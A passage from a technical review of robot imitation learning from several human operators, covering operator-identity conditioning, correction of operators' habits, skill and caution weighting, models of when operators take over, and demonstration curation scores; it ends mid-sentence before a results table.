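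When given operator 0's name, the robot often flattened a half-folded shirt again before continuing. Allshire and colleagues think it had learned operator 0's stricter standard for moving to the next stage. When given operator 1's name, it moved on more readily, and three of its five finished folds were low quality.

The times fit this explanation. If every unfinished trial ran to the limit, the completed ones took about 199 seconds on average with operator 0's name and 164 seconds with operator 1's, so the robot doesn't seem to have copied operator 1's slowness. The mean time in the table is longer for operator 1 because more of those trials ran out of time.

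Flattening a shirt again can also be a mistake. In a separate test, the robot started with a half-folded shirt, and the policy received no information about the folding stage. It flattened the shirt again in 5 of 10 trials, in four cases after the shirt was already folded or put away. Allshire and colleagues count this as a failure, because a folded shirt and a crumpled one can look alike. They don't report how often it happened under each operator's name, so some of the apparent strictness could come from the same confusion.

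If the robot did learn a standard for moving on, a policy might also learn an operator's caution from an identity label. Such a standard resembles a takeover threshold, since both determine how bad things must look before a person acts. The experiment included no takeovers, however, so it did not test this.

### How strong is the result?

Allshire and colleagues call operator identities "strictly beneficial" in training, even when nobody names an operator afterwards. Their evidence is that the policy trained with identities completed 6 trials and the one trained without them completed 4. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would have a probability of 0.66 by Fisher's exact test. For the best setting, which completed 8 trials against 4, the probability is 0.17, or about one in six. For naming one operator rather than the other, 8 completions against 5, it is 0.35.

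Scores and times were also better for the policy that was given operator identities, but they come from the same ten trials. An engineer would need about 100 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 40% and 60%.

Other settings changed the results about as much as the names did. In this system, each new sequence of actions must continue from a few of the robot's most recent actions. Reducing the number of these recent actions from four to one raised completions under operator 0's name from 5 to 8. Allshire and colleagues also report including identities in a fifth of the examples when pretraining their models, so the baseline may have started from a network already trained on some identities.

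The clearest difference is between the 8 completions with operator 0's name and the 2 from the policy trained only on operator 0's demonstrations (p = 0.02). The single-operator policy trained for 30,000 steps instead of 100,000 because it began to overfit, so the two policies differ in the amount of data and training as well as in the use of identities. The result suggests that operator 0's 19.5 hours of demonstrations were too few by themselves, but it doesn't show that the identities made the other operators' data useful. A fairer comparison would train a third policy on 19.5 hours from a mixture of people.

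### Labelling the run instead of the person

Operator 0's name may have helped simply because it stood for good folding. In that case, an engineer could label quality directly. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model with about five billion parameters. The model's training data include demonstrations, autonomous runs and interventions, but the published results don't isolate the effect of interventions.

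Each run has three labels: its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a mark on any stretch that contains a mistake. People add the last two. Training omits all three labels 15% of the time and each one separately 5% of the time. When the robot is deployed, the engineer asks for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length that only the fastest 15% of recorded runs achieved.

The engineer can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each step in which the policy refines noise into an action, it computes one adjustment with the labels and one without, then uses

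adjustment with labels + β × (adjustment with labels − adjustment without labels)

If the labels alone would raise some value by 0.2, then with β = 1.7, one of the settings Ai, Amin and colleagues use, it rises by 0.54. The same calculation would work with an operator's name, but it would exaggerate that person's bad habits along with the good ones.

A test of the labels compared eight laundry-folding models, trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human-collected data, with and without labels. With labels, performance kept improving as more data was added, even though the data's average quality fell. Adding data could make performance worse when there were no labels.

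Run labels have some advantages over operator names. A new operator's runs are usable as soon as someone has rated them, and a good operator's bad runs get low scores. But a left-side grasp and a right-side grasp would both be rated 5, so the labels don't separate preferred solutions. They also don't settle a dispute over caution, because whoever marks the mistakes has to decide whether letting the mug go forward at a risk of 0.5 was a mistake, which is what the two operators disagree about.

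### Correcting an operator's habits

Operator-conditioned policies reproduce what each person did, whereas MIND MELD (Mutual Information-driven Meta-learning from Demonstration) estimates what the person should have done. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) presents this method, designed for DAgger-style labelling, in which a person turns a steering wheel while watching a car that does not respond to it. Some people turn the wheel too far or not far enough, and some turn it too early or too late.

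The method learns these habits as follows:

1. Each participant watches the same twelve recorded drives in a simulator and steers as they think the car should. These are the calibration tasks.
2. A path planner and a steering controller work out the correct steering value o at every moment, for comparison with the person's value a.
3. A recurrent network summarises a short window of the person's steering as z.
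4. A second network receives z and a personal code w, and predicts the person's error, d.
5. A third network tries to recover the code from z and d. Its guess is ŵ.

Training adjusts the networks and everyone's codes together to minimise the average of

(ŵ − w)² + (d − (a − o))²

The second term makes the predicted error accurate. The first discourages the networks from ignoring the code and applying one average correction to everybody. It comes from a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much a person's steering and its predicted error reveal about their code:

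I(w; z, d) ≥ average of log g(w | z, d) + H(w)

H(w) is the uncertainty about the code beforehand, and g is the probability that the third network gives to the right code.

The corrected label is a − d, where a is the operator's action and d is the predicted error. If someone who habitually turns 50% too far gives a steering value of 1.5, the predicted error is 0.5 and the label becomes 1.0. The same value from an accurate driver should stay at 1.5.

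The networks receive the steering values but not the view of the road. They can therefore learn that someone steers late or too far, but not that the person misjudges a particular kind of gap.

Schrum and colleagues tested the method with 34 participants and report that it improved the labels by 63% on a drive held out of training. The networks had already trained on the same people's other drives, so this figure applies to familiar operators. The codes correlated strongly with how far people over- or under-steered (−0.69) and how late or early they reacted (0.70). The 2021 experiment didn't train a robot on the corrected labels.

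A year later, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues took that step in *MIND MELD*. The networks learned from 76 people and then stayed fixed while 42 new people used them. Labels on the calibration drives improved by 55% for the first group and 37.6% for the second. Each of the 42 then used three methods, in random order, to teach a simulated car to reach a large ball. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. The advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late.

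These corrective labels are closer to interventions than full demonstrations are. But some of the errors MIND MELD removes may come from steering a car that doesn't respond, and an operator who has taken over might make fewer. Participants also labelled every moment of each drive, so nobody had to choose when to take over. Schrum and colleagues say their method improves how people correct, and that engineers could combine it with HG-DAgger or Expert Intervention Learning, which deal with when people correct.

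A successor, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), has the robot use the learned habits to coach people on giving better demonstrations in a driving simulator. The coaching improved the demonstrations on both kinds of error (p < 0.001), and the robot learned new tasks better (p = 0.045). The evidence for the second result is weaker, but that result is the one that matters to an engineer who wants a better policy.

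### Keeping a style or removing it

MIND MELD needs a correct answer for every calibration task, so it assumes one best solution. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers prefer the scenic route to the fastest one. Similarly, if the planner passes an obstacle on the left, the method will treat an operator's choice to pass on the right as a large error and try to correct it. *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) still lists distinguishing preference from suboptimality as future work.

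An operator-conditioned policy would keep both routes and needs no correct answers, but it would also copy each operator's clumsiness. If a weak operator knocks the rack before hanging the mug, the policy learns to do the same when conditioned on that operator. MIND MELD could in principle turn the same corrections into useful labels if the clumsiness follows a regular pattern. It would help little with an operator who sometimes overshoots and sometimes stops short.

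MIND MELD changes labels that people gave, so it has nothing to change where a permissive operator let the robot continue. Operator conditioning can represent that approval if the log records who was supervising, but the engineer still has to decide whose intervention threshold the robot should follow.

### New operators and changing ones

A robot working alone doesn't need to be told which operator is on duty, because the engineer can set the operator label to anyone familiar from training or leave it blank. The fleet needs a label for a new operator only to learn from that person's interventions, and there are few of those at first. The policy can't make use of the new label until training has linked it to some behaviour.

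MIND MELD reduces the amount of data this takes. It starts a new person's code at the average of everyone else's, then adjusts only that code to fit the person's calibration drives. The 2022 study used 16 of these drives, the first four for practice. An engineer could do the same with an operator-conditioned policy that uses learned codes, adjusting only the new operator's code. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* estimates a person's code while they work, without correct answers for comparison.

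The average may be a poor starting point for a beginner. *Adaptor* (2026) tests remote-control methods on people with 30, 60 or 120 minutes of practice. Two comparison methods performed worse with less skilled operators, which *Adaptor* attributes to novices making movements that were not in the methods' training data. A code fitted to experienced operators could fail with novices for the same reason.

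Even a long-serving operator may never have dealt with a rare failure such as a jammed gripper. If the engineer gives the policy that operator's identity, the policy has no example of how they would handle the jam. It may combine their general habits with other people's recoveries, or do something that nobody would do. An engineer could leave the identity blank for anyone with only a handful of interventions, but then the policy learns nothing about that person's habits.

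Operators also change over time. Schrum and colleagues assume that each operator's style is constant, but expect this assumption to fail over longer periods. With a single label for operator B in the mug-hanging study, for example, the learner would treat B's behaviour in the first round and the later ones as the same, even though B held control for much less of the time in the later rounds.

Adding a date to the operator's name would separate each operator's early behaviour from their later behaviour, but it would leave less data for each label. For example, twelve operators labelled monthly for six months would need 72 labels. Allshire and colleagues have released anonymous operator identities and recording times for nearly 135,000 demonstrations, so researchers could test whether dated labels predict people's actions better than names alone. A similar test for takeovers would need a large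 log of interventions from known operators.

### When a name stands for something else

An operator's name may also give the policy information about where or when that person worked. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable remote-control system, compares the places where a robot's two arms met as people used it to split an egg. For one user, the average meeting point varied by site, largely because the height and position of the equipment changed the person's posture. It also differed between users at the same site. If each operator works at only one site, the log can't separate the operator's effect from the site's.

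*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes the conditions in which policies come to rely on such accidental links. Each part of the training set has little variety, and the parts differ greatly from one another. A fleet with one operator per site produces data of this kind, and the link can mislead the policy in two ways:

- The name can stand for the site. If the cautious operator always handles the heavy mugs, naming that operator may make the robot move as though every mug were heavy.
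- The site can stand for the name. If the background reveals who was supervising, the policy can ignore the identity input and behave cautiously wherever the cautious operator used to work. This can happen even without an identity input.

Allshire and colleagues had a related problem when they used interventions to teach a robot to fold boxes. They had recorded the earlier demonstrations inside a cage and the interventions outside it. When they trained on the interventions alone, the policy exploited this difference and performed worse. They got better results by taking 80% of the training data from the previous round, 10% from the new interventions and 10% from the rest of those runs.

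Before adding operator names to a policy's inputs, an engineer could train a simple classifier to predict the operator from the first camera image of each run, taken before anyone has acted. If its predictions are accurate, operators are correlated with settings, and rotating people between sites, shifts and tasks would help to separate the two. The engineer could then test the policy with different names at the same site and with the same objects. The shirt experiment did this in its tests, but the policy could still have linked a name to something else in the training data, such as the kind of shirts that one operator happened to fold.

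## Can each operator's reliability and caution be estimated and weighted?

An engineer can use operators' names during training, without passing them to the policy, to give each operator a reliability weight. This number sets how strongly that person's data influences one shared policy. MIND MELD changes the labels people give, whereas reliability weights keep the labels unchanged and reduce the influence of some. A supervisor who knows the team could set the weights by hand. In a large fleet, there may be nobody who knows how good each operator is, in which case the engineer has to estimate the weights from the data.

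### Estimating skill from agreement

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimated the weights and the policy together. Their method, ILEED, receives full demonstrations and the name of the person behind each one, but no ratings. It gives each demonstrator a skill vector ω, a short list of numbers for how good the person is at several skills. A network turns each state s into a list of the same length, f(s), for how much each skill matters there. The demonstrator's expertise in that state is

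ρ = sigmoid(f(s) · ω)

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the sigmoid turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has 2 for grasping and −1 for alignment. Their ρ is 0.88 where only grasping matters and 0.27 where only alignment matters. In practice the skills are learned during training, so they have no names.

ILEED assumes that every demonstrator is trying to follow the same best policy, with more or less noise. When actions are discrete, as in chess, a demonstrator follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks at random. When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, the demonstrator's actions spread around the best policy's actions, with the variance divided by ρ.

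This amounts to a weight on each label. Take a policy with a single average action μ in each state and a variance v. The cost of a recorded action a, meaning its negative log probability, is

ρ × (a − μ)² ÷ 2v − ½ log ρ + ½ log(2πv)

Training minimises the average cost. Since ρ multiplies the squared error, a label with ρ = 0.25 pulls on the policy a quarter as hard as a label with ρ = 1. (Dividing the standard deviation by ρ, instead of the variance, would make the weight ρ², or a sixteenth.) The term −½ log ρ grows as ρ falls, which stops the method from discounting everybody. For a demonstrator with the same ρ in every state, the cost is lowest when

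ρ = v ÷ average squared distance between the demonstrator's actions and μ

with 1 as the upper limit. So in this simple case, expertise is agreement with the shared policy, and the shared policy is a weighted average of what everyone did.

The data don't always determine ρ. Suppose everyone chooses the first of two possible actions 80% of the time. The best policy might do the same, in which case everyone is perfect, or it might always choose the first action, in which case everyone has a ρ of 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if the engineer knows the correct f(s) and the states share skills in a way that ties a person's expertise in one state to their expertise in others. The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state. That assumption fails for correction data, because a cautious operator stops the robot before it reaches the riskiest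 states.

### What ILEED achieved in 2022

The largest gains came from simulated demonstrators in simple grid worlds. In one where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 and behaviour cloning 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the policy behind the demonstrations. But ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten demonstrators were equally competent. Reweighting can't explain that second gap, so some of ILEED's advantage must come from something else.

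Beliaev and colleagues then compared ILEED with the published scores for recurrent cloning on robomimic's Square task:

| Square training data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of two people (average of three sets) | 50.2% | 57.6% | 7.4 |
| Two groups mixed (average of three sets) | 67.5% | 71.3% | 3.8 |
| All six people | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0 |

The table shows larger gains where demonstrators' skill varies less, the opposite of what we would expect if the gains came from discounting weak demonstrators. This may be because the method mainly helps with small datasets, since the sets from a single group have only 100 demonstrations. Each underlying score is an average of three training runs, and individual gains are often no larger than the variation between runs.

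Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED's expertise estimates against chess ratings, an independent measure of human skill. They took endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million online games and divided the players into five bands by rating. ILEED did not receive the ratings, but its estimates rose with each band, from 0.9207 for the weakest to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two differed by only 0.0001. Ranking five large bands is also much easier than ranking individual operators from a few dozen interventions each.

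All these tests used a single ρ for each demonstrator, because letting it vary by state did not improve results. Varying ρ by state did help in a constructed task of three grid worlds in a row, where each of three demonstrators was expert in one world and almost random in the others. ILEED scored 0.70 on this task, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for a version with one ρ per person. A fleet could have similar specialists, such as an operator who is good with cloth and poor with glass.

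### When the minority is right

In chess, agreement is a reasonable sign of skill if strong players tend to find the same good move while weak players make different mistakes. Agreement is misleading when a minority has a good reason to act differently. Suppose five operators supervise the mug-hanging robot in the band between the two thresholds. Four let it move forward (+1), and one always backs it away (−1). All five contribute the same number of steps, and each operator's actions have a standard deviation of 0.2.

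Alternating between the shared action and the weights shows where the method is heading:

| Round | Shared action | Weight of each of the four | Weight of the lone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | +0.96 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | +0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

By the third round, the lone operator's labels count about a hundredth as much as anyone else's, although that operator is exactly as consistent as the others. This happens because the model can represent a steady difference between operators only as noise. If the other four are overlooking a real danger, the method gives almost no weight to the only evidence of it in the data.

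A policy that can represent several actions offers some protection, because it could retain backing away as a second action with 20% probability. In this example, though, retaining both actions fits the data slightly worse than discounting the lone operator. An engineer who trained several versions and kept the one that fit best would therefore keep the version that ignores that operator's warning.

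Before applying a low weight, an engineer can check what caused it. The lone operator's average squared distance from the shared action is about 4.02, of which 0.04 is the operator's own scatter and 3.98 is the steady offset. A clumsy operator would have large scatter. A large offset with little scatter means the operator disagrees with the others, so someone should look at the recordings.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), a successor to ILEED, models this distinction. It assumes that each person pursues the true reward plus a personal deviation, with more or less randomness. The lone operator could then have a large deviation and little randomness, perhaps because they care more about avoiding collisions.

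But each person's actions reveal only the sum of the true reward and their deviation. Adding a term to the true reward and subtracting it from every deviation leaves the predictions unchanged, so the true reward can't be determined without a further assumption. Assuming that the deviations average to zero again gives the largest group the most influence.

How often the majority is wrong depends on who supervises the fleet. In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that experienced operators placed their waypoints consistently, so a method based on agreement might have rated them as skilled. But only 5 of the 27 participants were experienced. If the less experienced majority had all sent the robot into the same wrong tunnel, the method would have given their mistake more weight.

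### Modelling patterned mistakes

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as always approaching the rack too low, which ILEED's random noise describes badly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replace the noise with a second, unknown policy. Their model treats each person's data as a mixture:

data from person i = α_i × data from the best policy + (1 − α_i) × data from a poor policy

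α_i is the person's general expertise, which is the same everywhere. The model also gives each pair of state and action a score, the probability that it came from the best policy. The score represents expertise in a specific situation, so someone with an α of 0.3 can still supply many actions that score close to 1.

Their method, LEOS-IL, learns both quantities from the names attached to the data:

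1. It starts with random guesses for everyone's α.
2. It trains a network to predict who supplied each pair, and uses the current values of α to convert the predictions into scores.
3. It sets each person's α to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and starts again with new guesses if everyone's α comes out nearly the same.
5. An expert checks five pairs. If most of the answers contradict the scores, the method swaps the best and poor labels throughout.
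6. A policy practises in simulation by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward, and the method updates the scores using the policy's own runs.

Step 5 uses an expert because names alone can separate two kinds of behaviour without showing which is better. Suppose two people supply equal amounts of data, one with an α of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. If the network is 90% sure that a pair came from the first person, the pair is almost certainly good. But if their values of α were swapped, which would fit the data equally well, the same prediction would mean that the pair is almost certainly poor.

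Pan, Lu and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated bodies that learn to walk or swim, with six simulated demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. The last column in this table is an ideal comparison, an established imitation method (GAIL) trained only on the pairs that came from the best policy:

| Mean reward | Plain cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, best pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
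| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

The average error in the estimates of α was below 0.004. When all six demonstrators were poor, with true values between 0.05 and 0.15, the estimates ranked them correctly but were too high. On Ant, the weakest demonstrator's true value was 0.05, but the estimate was 0.15. Of the pairs that the method first marked as good, about a fifth were actually poor on one of the four bodies, and between a quarter and just over half were poor on the other three. The practice stage corrected most of these errors, and LEOS-IL still scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 1,377 for ILEED.

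These results are weak evidence about human operators. The six demonstrators were blends of the same two computer policies, as the method assumes, but real people make different mistakes from one another. The comparison with ILEED is also uneven, because LEOS-IL trained for three million simulated steps while ILEED had only the recordings. The table averages the last five saved versions of each policy, whereas ILEED's best saved version on Swimmer, chosen with the true reward, scored 345.

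LEOS-IL also requires the engineer to specify what share of the data is good, and the experiments used the true share. On Ant, where the true share was 10%, setting it to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low did little harm.

In a correction log, all human steps above a risk of 0.7 come from the permissive operator, so a network could identify that operator from the state alone, whatever the quality of the correction. LEOS-IL might then also treat a difference in caution as a difference in expertise, and score all late recoveries as good or all as poor.

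### Evidence from outside the data

The swap in step 5 shows that a little outside information can settle which kind of behaviour is better. In the tests on Ant, checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. With human operators, the checks would be most useful when consistent operators disagree, as in the band in the mug example. The person checking also has a takeover threshold, so a permissive expert would side with the four operators and a cautious one with the fifth.

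Engineers could estimate skill by having operators correct the robot in a few test scenes where a good response is already known. They could estimate caution by restarting a simulation from the moments when the lone operator took over, letting the robot continue, and counting the collisions. If the robot hits the hook in 30 of 100 restarts, the danger is real, and low agreement with the other operators is no reason to discount the lone operator's warning.

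### Learning from the decision not to intervene

ILEED and LEOS-IL learn from the actions people chose. MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) also learns from when people chose to intervene, using the takeover formula introduced earlier, which is called a probit model. The formula depends on the values of the operator's and the robot's actions, but MILE has no reward from which to compute those values.

Korkmaz and Bıyık get round this by assuming that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities, which gives

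probability of takeover = Φ((log π(own action) − average log π(robot's expected action) − c) ÷ n)

Here π is the human policy that MILE learns, c is the effort of stepping in, and n sets how random the decision is. In a simulated moon-landing task, Korkmaz and Bıyık used c = 3 and n = 1. With these values, the model gives a 24% probability of a takeover if the operator's action is ten times as likely as the robot's under π, and 95% if it is a hundred times as likely.

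MILE trains a policy π, which the robot will later use, and a second network, called the mental model, which predicts what the operator expects the robot to do. Half of the training objective measures how well the networks predict whether the operator intervenes at each step, and the other half is behaviour cloning on the human's actions. When the operator doesn't intervene, training lowers the predicted probability of a takeover, partly by making π favour what the operator expected the robot to do. Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius would instead train the policy to copy the robot's action.

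Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with five other methods in simulation, on the landing task and three robot-arm tasks, giving each method the same number of interventions. MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. However, the simulated operators used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, so MILE had the correct model of them from the start. The simulations show that MILE can use the timing of takeovers when operators behave as the formula predicts.

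In the physical test, a real operator supervised three runs in each of six rounds. The test used the same block-fitting task as the 10-person study and started from a policy that couldn't do it. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 runs, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. In the 10-person study, MILE also predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on each participant's earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover.

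MILE does not represent differences in caution between operators. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c and n by hand for each task and used the same values for every operator. On the physical robot, c was 70 and n was 100, so the model gives a 24% probability of a takeover even when the robot's expected action is as good as the operator's own. Because the model assumes so much randomness, it can treat consistent differences between operators as random variation.

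### A threshold for each operator

The obvious next step is to give each operator their own threshold. The model below is an untested extension of the probit idea, and a search found no published experiment that fits it to robot takeovers:

probability that operator k takes over = Φ((risk − threshold of k) ÷ noise)

Suppose the cautious operator has a threshold of 0.3, the permissive one has 0.7, and both have a noise of 0.1:

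| Risk | Cautious | Permissive | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.9% | almost 0% | 7.9% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 0.1% | 42.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 15.9% | 57.9% |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

At a risk of 0.5, each operator is highly predictable, but a model that pools their data would give a 50% chance of intervention. It would estimate a common threshold of 0.5 and a noise of about 0.22, wrongly implying that both operators are erratic.

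Noise here means that a person's threshold varies a little between approaches but stays fixed within each one. If the permissive operator instead made a new decision at every step, with a 2.3% chance of taking over each time, 20 steps at a risk of 0.5 would lead to a takeover in 37% of approaches.

Knowing the thresholds changes how much an engineer should read into each decision. Suppose a state is equally likely to be safe (risk 0.2) or dangerous (risk 0.5), and the engineer sees only what the operator did:

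| What the operator did | Probability that the state was dangerous |
|---|---|
| Cautious operator took over | 86% |
| Cautious operator did not take over | 3% |
| Permissive operator took over | almost 100% |
| Permissive operator did not take over | 49% |

When the cautious operator lets the robot continue, the state is very probably safe, but the engineer learns almost nothing when the permissive operator does the same. The permissive operator's takeovers, however, deserve more trust than the cautious operator's. A single reliability weight per person can't represent both differences.

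Published methods come close to parts of this model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes AIM, a method that learns an approximation of an expert's intervention rule so that the robot can ask for help by itself. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes a way to estimate, as a person works, their propensity to take control. It suggests alerting people whose propensity is too low, and building trust in the robot among people who seem to intervene too much. Neither description includes a separate risk threshold for each member of a group.

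### What the log must contain

An engineer can estimate each operator's threshold only if the log records who supervised every run, including those without a takeover. If risk rises gradually, the risk at a takeover shows roughly where the operator's threshold was on that occasion. If risk peaked at 0.5 without a takeover, the threshold was above 0.5. With noise of 0.1, twenty independent takeovers would determine an operator's average threshold to within about 0.04 either way. If the robot rarely gets into trouble on an operator's shifts, the engineer may learn only a lower bound on that operator's threshold.

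The engineer also has to measure risk separately from the takeovers. Adding 0.2 to every risk and every threshold leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, and so does doubling the risks, thresholds and noise together. From takeovers alone, the engineer can therefore learn that the two operators' thresholds differ by four times the noise, but not that they are 0.3 and 0.7. The engineer could give these numbers a meaning by defining risk as the measured share of runs that fail when the robot continues from similar states.

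The record of each run also needs to include the policy version. The risk associated with the same camera image can change after retraining, because the new policy may recover where the old one didn't. If the cautious operator supervised an early version and the permissive one a later version, an engineer who ignored the version could mistake an improvement in the robot for a difference between the operators.

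Operators also have to face comparable situations. Suppose the operator who seems cautious always handles heavy mugs, and the risk measure ignores weight, so it rates those mugs 0.4 too low. A takeover at a true risk of 0.7 is then logged as 0.3, and two people with the same threshold seem far apart. Rotating operators between tasks would expose the error, because the apparent threshold would change with the mugs and not with the person. Not every pair of operators has to share a shift. If operator A shares shifts with B, and B with C, the engineer can compare A with C through B.

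A new operator will have few takeovers, so the engineer can start from the group's average and move towards the individual's data as it accumulates. Suppose the group's thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a newcomer's threshold, estimated from their first takeovers, is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. Averaging the two values, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives an estimate of 0.34 for the newcomer.

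Even a well-measured threshold shows only when an operator takes over, not why, because poor skill or a busy shift can also delay a takeover. The log should therefore record how many robots the operator is supervising, and the engineer should judge corrections separately, for example by how far each one moves the robot towards success. Given what Teegavarapu and colleagues found about recent progress, the risk value should probably reflect the last few steps as well as the current state.

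The tunnel recordings would allow an easy first test, since all 27 participants watched the same four runs. Researchers could use the time the robot had been stuck as a stand-in for risk, fit each person's threshold on three tunnels, and predict when they would step in on the fourth. If personal thresholds predicted no better than one common threshold, there would be little reason to estimate them for a fleet.

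## When does removing data or whole operators help?

A reliability weight of zero removes everything an operator recorded. An engineer can also remove only individual runs or steps (a step is one observed state and the action taken in it). Choosing which data to keep is called curation.

In the mug example, someone who distrusts the permissive operator could drop all 100 of that operator's runs, only the 40 that ended in a late takeover, or only the steps in which the robot moved forward between the two thresholds. A smaller cut preserves more useful data, but it requires scoring short stretches of behaviour. Most published scores apply to whole demonstrations, and nearly all the evidence for them comes from full demonstrations.

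### Scores for predictable and smooth behaviour

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, introduced DemInf, which scores a demonstration by how closely its actions depend on what the robot observes. The measure is mutual information:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures the variety of actions in the whole dataset, and H(A | S) measures the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the state. Suppose a robot meets two states equally often. The mutual information is one bit if people always turn left in one state and right in the other. It is zero if they turn at random in both or always turn left, so people can't score well by ignoring the state.

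DemInf estimates each step's contribution by comparing the step with its nearest neighbours in the data, then averages these scores over each demonstration. The engineer removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Hejna and colleagues decided against removing single steps because some necessary actions are hard to predict. In good demonstrations of robomimic's Square task, the steps around the grasp scored lowest, so filtering single steps could delete the grasp.

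In May 2026, Sojib and colleagues proposed a score that ranks a dataset in about 10 seconds, compared with five hours for DemInf. To compute it, they split the path of the robot's hand into frequencies with a Fourier transform and add up the power at all frequencies. They reason that shaky, corrective movements add high frequencies, so they remove the demonstrations with the most power.

The published formula doesn't quite measure shakiness, however. By a standard result called Parseval's theorem, the power summed over all frequencies is proportional to

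number of steps × sum of squared positions

A smooth path and a jerky one therefore get the same score if they visit the same positions in a different order, while a longer demonstration usually gets a worse score. Duration could explain much of the metric's success, since the worse group took about twice as long as the better group on robomimic's Can task. Ranking the same demonstrations by duration alone would test this.

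### Scores based on the robot's own runs

A demonstration can succeed and still teach the robot something it can't do reliably. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, look for such demonstrations with a method called Demo-SCORE:

1. A first policy trains on all the demonstrations.
2. Several saved versions of it control the robot, and each run counts as a success or a failure.
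3. A small classifier learns to predict from a single state whether the run will succeed. Runs from a later version of the policy serve as a check against overfitting.
4. The classifier scores every state in each demonstration. The engineer keeps a demonstration if its average is above the classifier's average for the robot's own runs.

Demo-SCORE keeps demonstrations that resemble successful robot runs. When the robot had to pick a strawberry from a crowded plate, Demo-SCORE mostly removed demonstrations that approached the fruit from above, which the robot had copied badly.

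Resemblance doesn't prove that a demonstration caused a success or a failure. CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, tries to estimate the cause directly. It gives each test run an outcome of +1 for success or −1 for failure, and scores a demonstration as the average over test runs of

outcome × total effect of the demonstration on the robot's actions in that run

The effect is an estimate, from the network's gradients, of how much the log probability of those actions would rise if the demonstration had more weight in training. Suppose the effect is 0.3 in a failed run and 0.1 in a successful one. The failed run's effect is subtracted, so the average is (0.1 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = −0.1, and the demonstration is a candidate for removal. The method needs 100 test runs in simulation, or 25 on a physical robot.

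### A score for single steps

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, remove steps that make poor progress or repeat what the dataset already contains. To measure progress, a network looks at two images recorded two seconds apart and estimates how much time normally passes between such images. The score is

actual time − estimated time

If the robot drops an object and picks it up again, the two images may look almost the same. If the estimate is 0.25 seconds, the score is 1.75, which suggests that most of the two seconds was wasted. The method spreads this score over the steps involved and averages the result with the run's mean score.

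To find repetition, it compares short stretches of video together with their actions, and removes those that nearly match another stretch. Including the actions matters because people can do different things in scenes that look alike. In a sample of the stretches flagged for poor progress, Zhang and colleagues most often found slow movement, failed grasps or drops, and pauses.

### Results on human data

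Sojib and colleagues compared three of the scores by removing half of each dataset and training diffusion policies on the rest. Layman2 is the set of demonstrations from 15 novices described earlier. These are success rates for policies that received exact positions:

| Full demonstrations | Unfiltered | Highest skill labels | DemInf | CUPID | Spectral power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Can | 91% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
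| Robomimic Square | 87% | 85% | 89% | 77% | 90% |
| Layman2 Can | 31% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 86% |
| Layman2 Square | 44% | 73% | 66% | 27% | 79% |

Removing data helped most where the demonstrations were poorest. With images, removing data by spectral score raised success on the novices' data from 5% to 21% on Can and from 21% to 34% on Square, but on robomimic's Square data, success went from 87% to 85%.

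The average skill label of the remaining data predicted success poorly. On Layman2 Can, DemInf and CUPID kept data with almost the same average label (2.57 and 2.53 out of 3), yet the resulting policies succeeded 78% and 21% of the time, respectively. CUPID did better in the paper that introduced it, where a version that also scores quality beat the published diffusion policy on Transport with less than a third of the demonstrations.

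Other tests used different tasks and removed different shares. In the rows for SCIZOR, the share refers to steps, and the success rate before filtering is the final rate minus the reported gain:

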